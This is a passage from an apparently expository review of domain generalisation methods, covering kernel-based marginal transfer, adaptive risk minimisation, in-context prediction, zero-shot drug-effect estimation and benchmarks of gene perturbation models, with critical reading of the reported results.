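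Their version is a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new case with the training cases. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two things are, and theirs is a product of two:

$$\bar k\big((P_1,x_1),(P_2,x_2)\big)=k_P(P_1,P_2)\,k_X(x_1,x_2).$$

The prediction for an individual in the target is a weighted sum over all source records,

$$f(P_T,x)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}w_{ij}\,k_P(P_i,P_T)\,k_X(x_{ij},x),$$

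with weights $w_{ij}$ from training. A past patient therefore counts for more when both the patient and the hospital resemble the new ones. If $k_P$ is always 1, this is pooled training. If $k_P$ is 0 for any two different domains, each source gets its own separate model and the target gets nothing.

To compute $k_P$, the method scores the similarity of every input in one domain to every input in the other and averages the scores. It does the same within each domain, then combines the three averages into a distance between the two distributions. The value of $k_P$ decreases as this distance grows. With a suitable similarity score, the distance is zero only when the distributions are identical, so it reflects differences in shape as well as in mean.

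The guarantee again assumes that the domains are independent draws from one process. As the numbers of domains and records both grow, the error approaches the lowest that any predictor using $P_X$ and $x$ could reach, under technical conditions on the kernels, the loss and the input space. That lowest error may still be high. In the running example, it is 1.76 with a correlation of 0.9 and 5 with no correlation.

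The method can predict as well as someone who knows how inputs relate to outcomes in the target only if the distribution of inputs fully determines that relation. Blanchard and colleagues point out that their cell-sorting application implicitly assumes this, because the expert labels the cells just by looking at plots of the measurements. The assumption is much less plausible for hospital outcomes, which also depend on things that patient records don't contain, such as staffing.

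For Gaussian kernels, the gap between training error and expected error on new domains is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log K}{n}}+\frac1{\sqrt K}.$$

Adding domains does not shrink the first term, because the method estimates each domain's distribution from only $n$ inputs. This qualifies the advice to collect a few records from many hospitals. Ten patients from a hospital may be enough to contribute to a pooled average but too few to show what kind of hospital it is.

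An artificial experiment shows the same thing. Each domain is an ellipse at a random angle, and a point's label depends on which side of the long axis it lies. The average input is the same in every domain, so only the shape of the cloud of points reveals the angle. Pooled training was wrong about 50% of the time, regardless of the amount of data. The table gives the error of marginal transfer learning.

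| Labelled records per domain | 16 source domains | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36.0% | 33.1% | 31.7% |
| 32 | 30.4% | 29.3% | 23.9% |
| 256 | 23.8% | 7.2% | 1.3% |

Gains on real data were more modest. With 20 source patients, marginal transfer learning sorted cells with an error of 8.6% to 8.7%, against 9.3% to 9.5% for pooled training. The gain was larger for predicting the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings when there were 35 source patients with 100 recordings each. The typical error was then 7.5 points on the clinical scale, against about 12. But with ten patients and 28 recordings each, marginal transfer learning did worse than pooling, at 15.0 points against 13.8.

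Holzleitner, Pereverzyev and Zellinger (2023), in *Domain Generalization by Functional Regression*, note that it was unknown how fast marginal transfer learning approaches its limit, and they propose a variant whose speed they can bound. The variant fits a separate predictor in each source domain, then a linear map from input distributions to predictors. The running example uses the same procedure, with single baselines in place of whole functions. If the true relation is linear apart from random noise, and some technical conditions hold, the excess error shrinks at a rate between $1/\sqrt K$ and $1/K$. In the running example, the excess over 1.76 is roughly $0.76\times 2/K$, so it shrinks at the faster of these rates.

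### Meta-training a model to adjust to a batch

Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to deep networks in *Adaptive Risk Minimization* and described it as meta-learning. Their method, ARM, has a prediction model with weights $\theta$ and an adaptation procedure $h$ that turns $\theta$ into adjusted weights $\theta'$ using only unlabelled inputs. Each training step goes as follows.

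1. Pick a source domain at random and draw a batch of labelled examples from it, typically 50.
2. Hide the labels and compute $\theta'=h(\theta,x_1,\dots,x_n)$.
3. Predict the batch with $\theta'$ and measure the loss against the labels.
4. Change $\theta$, and any parameters of $h$, to reduce that loss.

At the target, the model repeats step 2 on a batch of unlabelled inputs and then predicts. MLDG also simulates an unseen domain during training, but it tests a model that will stay fixed at the target, whereas ARM tests the model after the same adjustment it will make there.

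Zhang and colleagues tried three forms of $h$. The first is a small context network that converts each input into a vector and passes the batch average to the prediction model, much like a learned version of marginal transfer. The second uses batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals by their mean and variance, but computes these statistics from the target batch instead of using those from training. The third takes a gradient step on a learned loss that needs no labels.

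Unlabelled samples of a new writer's handwriting can help a model read ambiguous characters. One writer's "a" may look exactly like another's "2", so no fixed classifier can get both right. The ARM model misread an ambiguous "a" as "2" when given two unlabelled characters from a new writer, but read the same image correctly when given 50, which included clear examples of both characters.

The table shows average accuracy on new writers and on photographs with corruptions, such as fog or motion blur, that were mostly absent from training. CIFAR-10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C are collections of corrupted photographs.

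| Method | New writers | CIFAR-10-C | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 80.1% | 69.8% | 41.4% |
| Batch statistics from the target, no meta-training | 81.1% | 79.4% | 42.8% |
| ARM with batch statistics | 85.7% | 80.9% | 44.9% |
| Context network, training batches that mix domains | 81.5% | 68.2% | 42.3% |
| ARM with context network | 85.7% | 79.2% | 43.3% |

Recomputing the batch statistics, which needs no meta-learning, added 9.6 of the 11.1 points gained on CIFAR-10-C. On handwriting it added only 1.0 of the 5.6 points, and meta-training added the rest. The two context-network rows differ only in whether each training batch came from a single domain. Single-domain batches added 4 points on handwriting, 11 on CIFAR-10-C and 1 on Tiny ImageNet-C, so the network seems to learn something from seeing inputs grouped by domain. Zhang and colleagues chose these datasets because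 they expected adaptation to help there, so the gains are weak evidence of how often it helps elsewhere.

The target inputs need not all arrive at once. Models trained on batches of 50 came close to their full accuracy after 25 inputs on Tiny ImageNet-C and after ten on rotated digits.

### Unlabelled inputs as context

Averaging over a batch can lose the one past example that matters. ICRM, the method in *Context is Environment* (Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues, 2023), keeps every example. It uses a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. The transformer takes a sequence of inputs from one domain (a source domain during training) and predicts each label from the current input and all the earlier ones. The earlier inputs come without labels, unlike the worked examples people usually put in a language model's prompt.

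With no earlier inputs, the ideal ICRM predictor is the pooled one. With a very long sequence from a source domain, it becomes the best predictor for that domain, provided that the inputs identify what distinguishes the domain. For new domains, Gupta and colleagues prove a result for a simple case in which each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cluster. A procedure can find the two clusters from unlabelled inputs, but it has to take their labels from the most similar source domain. If the target's clusters are closer to a source's clusters with the labels swapped than to those of any actual source, the procedure finds the right clusters but gives every case the wrong label.

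A linear example from the same paper is close to the running example. The outcome is $y=\alpha x_1+\beta\mu_d+\varepsilon$, where $\mu_d$ is the average of a second input, $x_2$, in domain $d$. Pooled training has to use $x_2$ as a poor substitute for $\mu_d$, and if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated, it also gets the effect of $x_1$ wrong. With $\mu_d$ added as an input, one formula is correct in every domain. This is like a correlation of 1 in the running example.

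Gupta and colleagues compared ICRM with pooled training and ARM on four image datasets, including Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue slides from an unseen hospital. The last column gives results for a version of ICRM trained on sequences that mixed all the domains.

| Dataset | Pooled training | ARM, 100 target inputs | ICRM, no target inputs | ICRM, 100 target inputs | ICRM trained on mixed domains, 100 target inputs |
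|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New writers | 79.3% | 84.6% | 78.7% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Rotated digits | 94.2% | 95.5% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6% | 59.7% | 92.0% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8% | 31.0% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

The handwriting results match the theory. ICRM gained 9 points from the new writer's unlabelled characters, and most of its advantage disappeared when the training sequences mixed writers. On Camelyon17, however, ICRM beat pooled training by 23 points before it had any inputs from the target hospital, and it did slightly worse with them. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training on sequences produces better image features. That may be right, since the same transformer without sequences reached only 50.1%, but the improvement did not come from adapting to the hospital. Reporting only the results with 100 inputs would have hidden this.

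ARM did worse than pooled training on the last two datasets, although Zhang and colleagues found a gain on Tiny ImageNet-C with a different network and tuning procedure. ARM dropped to 49.5% on new writers when it had no target inputs, because it had never trained without a batch. ICRM trains at every sequence length, including zero, so it is safer to use on a hospital's first patient.

### When unlabelled inputs can help

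Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, give conditions that explain much of this pattern. Let $E$ be the identity of the domain and $S$ a set of unlabelled inputs from it. The set can improve predictions only if

$$I(E;S\mid X)>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(Y;E\mid X)>0 .$$

$I(A;B\mid X)$ is the conditional mutual information, which is positive when $B$ provides information about $A$ beyond what $X$ provides. The first condition requires the set to add information about the domain to what the individual's own input provides. It fails if a model can identify the domain from a single input, such as a photograph with an obvious style. The second requires the outcome to depend on the domain among individuals with the same input. It fails under covariate shift, where only the distribution of inputs differs between domains, so the ideal predictor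 then gains nothing from a set of target inputs.

If the set identifies the domain exactly, the second condition guarantees some benefit. Otherwise, even both conditions together may not. Suppose hospitals A and B have identical patients but different baselines, while hospital C has different patients. A set of patient records can distinguish C from A and B, and knowing the hospital would improve predictions at A and B. But the records cannot distinguish A from B, which is the only distinction that matters for the predictions.

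An analyst can check the conditions on the source domains by training ordinary models and comparing them. One pair of models predicts the domain, with and without the set. Another predicts the outcome, with and without the domain's name. Müller and colleagues did this on three kinds of data:

- In an artificial dataset, outcomes rise with $x$ within each domain but fall across domains. One input identified the domain 86% to 91% of the time and 32 inputs always did. Both conditions held, and the set improved predictions in known and new domains.
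- On PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a single image identified the style 99.7% of the time. The set brought no benefit.
- On OfficeHome, another image collection with several styles, accuracy at identifying the style rose from 86% with one image to 98% with four. But telling the classifier the style did not help it recognise the object, so the set was useless again.

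This is one reason pooled training is hard to beat on the standard image benchmarks. Handwriting is a more favourable case for using unlabelled inputs, because one character gives little information about the writer, and the writer's habits affect which character a shape represents.

These checks can mislead if the model is too simple, because the domain may then look informative when it is not. For example, if a straight line is fitted to a curved relation, the domain's name may help only by correcting the misfit. More importantly, even when the domain's name does help within the sources, there may be no way to extend the relation to a new domain. In the Dutch case, the third hospital's unlabelled records would have shown how many of its patients had had heart surgery. But only one source hospital performed such surgery, so the source data could not show how the risk of these patients varies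 between hospitals.

### Detecting a target unlike the sources

Unlabelled inputs can also indicate that a target lies outside the range of the sources. Müller and colleagues use the part of their network that describes the domain to turn a set of inputs into a summary vector, then measure its distance to the five nearest summaries from the training data. They set a threshold that 95% of held-out sets from the source domains stay below, and treat any set beyond it as coming from a new kind of domain. About one in twenty sets from familiar domains is therefore wrongly flagged as new.

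They tested this on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. The background colour matched the label 90% of the time in one source domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the target. An ordinary model learned to use the colour, while a second model used only the digit's shape. They applied the ordinary model to sets the test classed as familiar and the shape model to those it classed as unfamiliar.

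| Model | Accuracy in source domains | Accuracy in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Shape model | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Choice based on a set of inputs | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Choice based on one input | 84.0% | 14.0% |

Every combination of digit and colour in the target also occurs in the sources, so no single image is unusual. Detecting that the combinations have become more or less common takes a set of images, here 1,024. The result also depends on a good fallback, the shape model, which Müller and colleagues trained on data in which colour was unrelated to the label. Someone facing a truly unknown target could not usually arrange this.

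In a second test, they predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, treated each season as a domain, and left out winter. The set-based distance separated winter from the other seasons perfectly (an AUROC of 100%, against 58% for single inputs). But using the set barely improved predictions for winter, where the squared error was 5.7 with it and 6.1 without it. In the known seasons, the model that used the set had an error of 2.1. So a set of unlabelled inputs can reliably reveal a new domain while giving the model almost no help in adapting to it.

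A target that passes the test is not necessarily safe, because the test uses only inputs. In the running example, the test would flag a target whose average score is far from the sources', where error in the fitted slope matters most, but it would not detect that a target lies far off the line.

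## Using a description of the target or its other outcomes

A hospital that opens next year has no patient records yet, but its size, region and planned services are already known. Chemists know the structure of a new drug before anyone takes it. If such facts are related to outcomes across the source domains, an analyst can learn the relationship from those domains and apply it to the target.

The model then takes two inputs, the individual's $x$ and a description $w_d$ of the domain. Training minimises the same average loss as pooled training, with $f(x,w_d)$ in place of $f(x)$. The prediction in the target domain is $f(x,w_T)$, where $w_T$ is the target's description. Each fixed description gives a function of $x$ alone, so the model in effect maps descriptions to predictors. Marginal transfer learning is the special case in which the description is the domain's distribution of inputs.

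In the running example, suppose the description is a single number, such as nurses per bed, and it explains half of the variance of the baselines. That leaves a variance of 2 out of the original 4, so someone who knew the exact line relating the description to the baseline would have an expected error of 3. An analyst who fits the line to the source hospitals must multiply that 2 by the same factor as for the average severity score. The expected error is then 6 with four sources, which is no better than ignoring the description, and 3.1 with 40.

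Most descriptions contain more than one number. If $p$ normally distributed attributes together explain half of the variance, and the analyst fits them by ordinary least squares, the expected error is

$$1+2\left(1+\frac1K\right)\frac{K-2}{K-p-2}.$$

| Source domains | No description | 1 attribute | 5 attributes | 20 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 | – | – |
| 10 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 6.9 | – |
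| 40 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |

A dash means there are too few sources to fit the attributes. With 40 hospitals, using a description with twenty attributes makes predictions slightly worse than using no description, although it contains as much information as the single number. Penalising large coefficients would reduce the harm, but adding patients per hospital would not, because each hospital supplies only one description.

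### Effects of a drug that nobody has taken

Drugs are a more promising case than hospitals, because there are hundreds of them and their descriptions are rich. Nilforoshan, Moor and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-shot causal learning*, try to predict how a drug will affect a particular patient when there are no data on anyone who took it. Their method, CaML (causal meta-learning), treats each drug as a domain. The quantity it predicts is

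$$\tau_w(x)=\mathbb E\big[Y(w)-Y(0)\mid X=x\big],$$

the difference between the average outcome of patients like $x$ with drug $w$ and without it. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient, so even the source drugs come without labels for this quantity. CaML has to construct them first.

1. For each source drug, collect the patients who took it and a sample of patients who did not.
2. Fit a model $\hat\mu_0(x)$ of the outcome among the patients who did not take it.
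3. Give each treated patient a "pseudo-outcome", $\tilde\tau=Y-\hat\mu_0(X)$.
4. Train one neural network, across all source drugs, to predict $\tilde\tau$ from the patient's history and the drug's description.

Suppose untreated patients of some type have a 0.1% risk of a side effect. A treated patient of that type who develops it gets a pseudo-outcome of 0.999, and one who does not gets −0.001. Neither number is close to the drug's effect, but if 3 in 1,000 such treated patients develop the side effect, the pseudo-outcomes average 0.002, which is exactly the increase in risk. The pseudo-outcomes are noisy but right on average, provided that $\hat\mu_0$ is right.

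The meta-learning is in step 4. CaML uses Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML that needs no second derivatives. Each round picks one drug, copies the current weights $\theta$, takes $k$ gradient steps on that drug's patients to reach $\theta'$, and then moves the original weights part of the way there:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\beta(\theta'-\theta).$$

With $k=1$ this is ordinary pooled training. The finished network goes to the new drug unchanged and receives only its description.

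The method depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the records contain everything that influences both who gets a drug and what happens to them. The second is that a single smooth function $\tau(w,x)$ covers all drugs, so that drugs with similar descriptions have similar effects. For the version with $k=1$, Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a bound on the excess error. Apart from a term for the network's complexity, the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of source drugs, and it is smaller when effects change slowly with the description. More patients per drug only reduce the noise in the labels.

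The main experiment used insurance claims from 30.6 million Americans, covering 745 drugs. The outcome was pancytopenia, a dangerous shortage of all types of blood cell, within 90 days of the first prescription. Each drug's description was a list of 256 numbers computed from its position in a large graph of biomedical knowledge, which links drugs to things such as the proteins they act on. Ten drugs were targets, and two more were used to choose settings. Nilforoshan and colleagues trained only on patients who had never taken a target drug.

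The main measure, RATE, is the average effect among the patients with the highest predicted effects minus the average effect among everyone who took the drug. A RATE of 0.38 for the top 0.2% means that the drug raised these patients' risk by 38 percentage points more than it raised the risk of the average patient who took it. The T-learner in the table fits separate outcome models for treated and untreated patients and takes the difference between their predictions. CaML uses the RA-learner to construct its pseudo-outcomes, but the RA-learner in the table learns from a single drug. GraphITE and SIN are earlier methods that also use a description of the treatment.

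| Method | Trained on patients who took the target drug | RATE, top 0.2% | RATE, top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-learner | Yes | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| T-learner | Yes | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| CaML | No | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| CaML with pooled training instead of Reptile | No | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| T-learner with drug descriptions | No | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| GraphITE | No | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| SIN | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Nilforoshan and colleagues compared CaML with seven models trained on the target drug's own patients. CaML matched the best of them and clearly beat the other six. Reptile, its meta-learning update, accounts for a good part of this result, since without it CaML did no better than a simpler method given the same descriptions. This is one of the few clear gains from a meta-learning update over pooled training with the same information. CaML also beat every alternative on pairs of target drugs, after training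 only on single drugs.

The second experiment, on how 99 cell lines respond to about 10,000 small molecules, gave a much smaller gain. Each molecule's description came from its chemical structure. Predicting the mean gave a squared error of 3.78 on the 50 most responsive genes, and CaML reduced this to 3.56. Reptile contributed 0.01 of the difference. Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest that Reptile helps more with the claims data because each drug has hundreds of thousands of patients, which allows many training steps on one drug without reusing data. The choice of pseudo-outcome mattered far more than Reptile, as a different formula raised the error to 4.28, worse than predicting the mean.

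The claims result is impressive, but predicting the effects of a newly invented drug is harder. All ten target drugs were known to cause pancytopenia, so the experiment shows that CaML can find the patients most at risk from a dangerous drug, not that it can tell which new drugs are dangerous. The targets also had between 100,000 and a million patients each. A knowledge graph contains much more information about drugs that have been in use for years, possibly including side effects that doctors discovered only through that use, than about a new molecule. RATE is also estimated from the same kind of records as the training labels. If doctors prescribe a drug to sicker patients for reasons not recorded in the claims, both the labels and the score are biased in the same direction.

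### When a description changes the prediction

Zhu and colleagues work out how much a description can lower the best achievable error rate, from $R^*_{\text{pool}}$ without it to $R^*_{\text{DI}}$ with it. Take the best predictor with a description and the best one without. Wherever the two agree, the description gains nothing. Wherever they disagree, the gain depends on how sure the better-informed predictor is, which Zhu and colleagues measure by the margin $\gamma(x,m)$, the probability of the likeliest class minus that of the second likeliest:

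$$\mathbb E\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbb 1_{\text{disagree}}\big]\ \le\ R^*_{\text{pool}}-R^*_{\text{DI}}\ \le\ P(\text{disagree}).$$

Suppose half of all hospitals perform heart surgery, and patients with a particular record have an 80% chance of a complication in those hospitals and 30% in the others. Without a description of the hospital, the chance is 55%, so the best guess is always "complication", which is wrong 45% of the time. With the description, the best guess becomes "no complication" in hospitals that don't perform heart surgery, and the error rate falls to 25%. The two predictors disagree half the time, with a margin of 40 points, so the lower limit on the gain is 20 points. This equals the actual gain, as it always does when there are only two classes.

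If the two chances were 80% and 60%, the best guess would be "complication" everywhere, so the description would not improve accuracy, but it would still improve the predicted risks, which are often what a hospital wants. The theorem counts only wrong classifications, so it understates the value of a description to someone who needs calibrated probabilities. A bound of the same form applies to the remaining gap between a description and full knowledge of the domain.

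Zhu and colleagues use the term "posterior drift" for cases where the same input calls for different answers in different domains. If the margin is always at least $\gamma$, and two random descriptions lead to different answers for the same input with probability at least $\epsilon$, the gain from using the description is at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$. If one classifier is best in every domain, a description cannot help a sufficiently flexible model, but it can help a simple one. For example, if the right threshold is 1 in a domain where $x$ runs from 0 to 2, and 5 in a domain where it runs from 4 to 6, a single threshold cannot serve both, but a threshold that depends on the description can.

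Their experiments fit this account, though the results of one look suspiciously good. The task was to predict how positive or negative an annotator would rate a sentence on a five-point scale. Annotators disagreed about 40% of the time. Each annotator was a domain, described by a profile of twelve details such as age, income, education and politics.

| Task | Description | Pooled training | With the description |
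|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of sentences | Annotator's profile | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Star ratings of product reviews | 20 other reviews by the same person, without ratings | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Image styles (PACS), small image model | A phrase such as "a pencil sketch" | 87.6% | 89.0% |
| Image styles (PACS), large image model | The same | 96.1% | 96.3% |

Demographic details alone seem unlikely to explain 41 points of accuracy. Twelve details come close to identifying one person among 1,481 annotators, and a model that recognises a person can use that person's other judgements. Zhu and colleagues describe the reviewers in the second task as unseen, but do not say this of the 878 annotators in their test set. A linear classifier on fixed text features gained less than one point from the profiles, while a small neural network gained 23 to 30 points. This pattern would appear if the network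 recognised individuals from combinations of details, but also if judgements really depended on combinations of traits. An analyst could distinguish these explanations by testing only on annotators who are absent from the training data and checking that none of their profiles closely matches a training profile.

The gain on star ratings better indicates what to expect in a new domain, because the model learned from 1,252 source reviewers and was tested on 1,334 new ones. Accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile rose by a similar amount, from 55.1% to 56.4%.

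### A few relevant features

Sometimes nobody can describe the whole target, but an expert can name one or two inputs that matter in it. A security analyst, for example, may know which features mark a new kind of malware before having any samples of it. Kumagai, Iwata and Fujiwara (2024), in *Zero-Shot Task Adaptation with Relevant Feature Information*, use such hints to build a classifier. Their targets are pairs of unseen classes, such as texts about football and basketball, so the problem is closer to zero-shot learning in its older sense than to predicting for a new hospital.

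The hint might be that the word "offside" indicates football. Counting such words does badly, because most texts contain none of them. The method instead generates 50 artificial inputs at random, changes the relevant feature in each one, and adjusts the last layer of a neural network until the predicted probability of football moves in the right direction. This inner loop needs no real data from the target. The outer loop trains the rest of the network on labelled source tasks, so that a last layer fitted this way classifies real examples well.

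Across four datasets, with two or four relevant features per task, accuracy averaged 67.9%, compared with 64.7% for the best of nine alternatives. Without training on source tasks, the same procedure reached 58.7%. When the inner loop used labelled examples during training but feature hints at test time, accuracy was 51.3%, close to guessing. The gain from meta-learning therefore depended on training the inner loop with the same kind of information that would be available for the target. On one dataset, where the task was to classify web addresses by topic, no method got above 54%.

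Kumagai and colleagues obtained the hints, the relevant features for each target, by fitting a logistic regression to the target's labelled data and taking the features with the largest weights. A human expert who has never seen the labels might choose worse features.

### Other outcomes from the target group

Labels for other outcomes can take the place of a description. If a hospital records deaths but not returns to intensive care, its baseline for deaths can serve as its description, and the formulas for a single attribute apply. *Zero-Shot Meta-Learning for Small-Scale Data From Human Subjects* (Jiang, Lerman and Ferrara, 2022) builds this idea into a neural network for trials with a few dozen people per group. In the motivating case, a trial assigns people to a diet or to fitness training, and only the fitness group takes a fitness test afterwards. A model trained on that group alone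 would predict the diet group's scores as if its members had also trained.

One part of the network processes a person's features, another stores an embedding (a short list of learned numbers) for each treatment group, and a final layer combines the two. The model receives no description of the treatments. If the fitness test were the only training outcome, the diet group's embedding would never affect the training loss and would keep its random starting values. Jiang and colleagues therefore train on other measurements taken after the treatment in both groups, such as body composition or aerobic capacity. The held-out group supplies both inputs and labels for training, except labels for the outcome of interest.

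The procedure is an extension of Reptile.

1. Pick one of the other post-treatment measurements and draw a few people from each group.
2. Starting from $\theta$, train on the people outside the held-out group.
3. Continue training on people in the held-out group, and call the resulting weights $\tilde\theta$.
4. Move the starting weights towards the result, $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\varepsilon(\tilde\theta-\theta)$, with a step size $\varepsilon$ that declines to zero.
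5. After many rounds, train from $\theta$ on the outcome of interest in the other groups, and predict it for the held-out group.

Jiang and colleagues print the update in step 4 as $\theta+\varepsilon(\theta-\tilde\theta)$, where the second term has the wrong sign. With $\theta=2$, $\tilde\theta=3$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, the correct update gives 2.25, but the printed one gives 1.75, which is further from the trained value $\tilde\theta$.

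They tested the method on two randomised trials and one observational study. In the first trial, 53 students did fitness training, 66 did fitness and cognitive training, and 57 did both plus meditation. The model had to predict whether each student improved on five fitness tests. The second trial assigned 33 people to each of two exercise programmes and measured three outcomes. The observational study tracked the daily mood of 127 hospital workers and grouped the days by kind of unusual event.

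With three groups, each target has only two source domains, and with two groups it has only one. That is too few to estimate reliably how group differences in one outcome relate to differences in another, so the method has to assume the relation. If one exercise programme produced smaller gains on the other measurements, the model will tend to predict smaller gains on pull-ups too, and there is not enough data to check whether this is right. To make the assumption more plausible, Jiang and colleagues can restrict training to measurements that correlate with the outcome of interest among people in the source groups, although a correlation between individuals need not hold between treatments.

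In both trials the method had the highest average AUC for every held-out group, ahead of random forests, boosted trees, logistic regression and nearest neighbours. Its averages were about 0.60, where 0.50 is chance. For the students who did only fitness training, the average was close to 0.65. These are weak predictions from small samples. For a single outcome in a group of 55, half of whom improved, an AUC of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.08.

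Other models did better than the method on the 1.5-mile run and the shuttle run, where the treatments hardly differed in their effects, and in predicting mood after minor good or bad events. The method's clearest success was on days with a major bad event, where its squared error was more than 60% lower than that from predicting the source mean, but there were only 45 such days.

AUC is also a poor test of the central idea. It measures how well a model ranks people within the held-out group, and adding the same amount to everyone's score does not change the ranking. If the final layer is a simple weighted sum, as Jiang and colleagues' account suggests, the group's embedding only adds a constant to each score. The gain in AUC must then come from something else, perhaps better features learned by training on many measurements. The mood study used squared error, which does fall when the model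 shifts a whole group's predictions correctly, and there the method did best on the most unusual group.

Jiang and colleagues also tuned every model by cross-validation "over all test groups and all target variables", so the supposedly unseen outcomes helped to choose the settings. The simpler models had the same advantage, but the meta-learner had more than a dozen settings to adjust and so more room to fit these particular groups. The AUC would probably be lower for a new group. Jiang and colleagues also don't say whether the simpler models received the other post-treatment measurements as inputs. A logistic regression that predicts the long jump from strength and body composition measured after treatment would be the natural baseline.

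### Unseen gene perturbations

The largest test of predicting from descriptions comes from biology. Laboratories can perturb living cells by turning a chosen gene down or up, then measure how thousands of other genes respond. Testing every gene in every cell type, let alone every pair of genes, is too expensive, so researchers want to predict the response to untested perturbations. Each perturbation is a domain, and what biologists know about the gene is its description. There are often hundreds or thousands of source domains, so conditions look favourable for this kind of prediction.

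Several deep-learning models claim to do this. GEARS uses the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes do, to relate an untested gene to tested ones. scGPT and scFoundation learn a representation of each gene from measurements on millions of unperturbed cells. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared GEARS, scGPT and other models with two very simple predictors. One always predicts the average over the training perturbations, like predicting $\bar a$ in the running example. The other is a linear model with a description,

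$$\hat Y=GWP^\top+b,$$

where each row of $G$ describes a measured gene in ten numbers, each row of $P$ describes a perturbed gene in ten numbers, $W$ holds the 100 weights that training fits, and $b$ is the average.

No deep model consistently beat either baseline on unseen single genes. For pairs of genes, adding the effects of the two single perturbations gave a clearly lower error than any deep model, although the deep models had also trained on 62 pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check the code, to reduce the risk of having run a model badly. The comparison used four datasets, all from cancer cells. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, independently found that a simple baseline beat the deep models.

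Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used the linear model to test which descriptions were useful. With the gene representations from GEARS or scGPT, it did as well as those models or better. Representations learned from unperturbed cells added little. Responses to the same perturbations in a different cell line consistently worked best. These are again other outcomes from the target domain, because the perturbation is new in one kind of cell but its effect has been measured in another.

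Defenders of the deep models replied that the benchmarks measured the wrong thing. Many perturbations change the same genes, for example by stressing the cell. If this shared response accounts for 80% of the variance in how genes change under a perturbation, predicting it alone gives a correlation of 0.89 with the truth, without any information about the particular gene perturbed. *Systema* (2025) therefore evaluates how well a model predicts the difference between one perturbation and the others. On ten datasets, simple averages still performed about as well as GEARS and scGPT on the usual measures. Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber made the same point about inflated correlations in a workshop talk published by EMBL (2025).

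*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* tests the evaluation measures by checking whether each one separates a prediction known to be good from one known to be uninformative. Across 14 datasets, average squared error and correlation with the change from untreated cells often failed this check. On measures that passed, which either give more weight to the genes that respond or use rankings, deep models beat the mean and the linear model. This is a fair objection to the claim that deep models learn nothing. However, beating the mean is a weak test, and the result does not show that the models' predictions are good enough to replace an experiment.

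Later comparisons support parts of both positions. In *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) ran eight methods on six datasets with 86 to 2,393 perturbations. The table shows averages over the datasets, calculated on the genes that responded most.

| Method | Description of the perturbed gene | Correlation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
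| Random forest | Gene Ontology | 0.55 | 0.127 |
| Random forest | scFoundation representation | 0.52 | 0.118 |
| Average of training perturbations | None | 0.49 | 0.124 |
| Linear (bilinear) model | Learned from the training data | 0.48 | 0.143 |
| GEARS | Gene Ontology | 0.45 | 0.165 |
| LPM, a large neural network | Learned from the training data | 0.27 | 0.251 |

The description helps by only a few hundredths, and only with a suitable model. GEARS and the best random forest both use the Gene Ontology, but GEARS did worse than using no description. Panagopoulos and colleagues ran every method with its default settings, which may have hurt the neural networks more than the forests.

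They also found a flaw in a common way of scoring these models. Many models predict one average profile per perturbation, and the scoring software copies it to match the number of real cells. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, the test statistic is about 7.6 times too large. Even a baseline that always predicted the average untreated cell appeared to find significant changes in 69% of cases.

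Newer deep models do not consistently beat simple baselines. *OCCAM* (2026) introduces a model that beat four other trained models in 8 of 12 comparisons on new cell lines, but came first in only 5 of 12 when simple baselines were included. On embryonic stem cells measured with a different technique, all five deep models had at least ten times the error of predicting the untreated average. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports a similar result for the related problem of predicting how an unseen group of cells responds to a known stimulus. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) is more encouraging about descriptions. In one dataset, representations computed from written summaries of what genes do gave the best predictions for the genes that responded, but on the largest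 dataset all the models' correlations were modest.

*The Delta Gap* (2026) helps to explain why a good description is valuable and hard to find. On a large dataset where a simple linear baseline beat every deep variant, the paper also predicts the response to an unseen perturbation by averaging the measured responses to the most similar training perturbations. The correlation with the true response was 0.21 when GEARS's own predictions determined which perturbations were similar, and 0.59 when the true response did. The second method can't be used in practice, because it uses the answer to choose the neighbours. But its result means that the training data did contain perturbations with similar effects, and that the available description of the gene mostly failed to identify them.

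## Pretrained models that are called zero-shot

Most people who need a prediction have a handful of source domains, not the hundreds available for drugs or genes. One way to make up for this is to learn from unrelated datasets. A pretrained model, or foundation model, is trained once on a very large collection of datasets and then makes predictions for a new one without updating its weights. This is meta-learning in which each dataset is a task and the inner loop is a single pass through the network.

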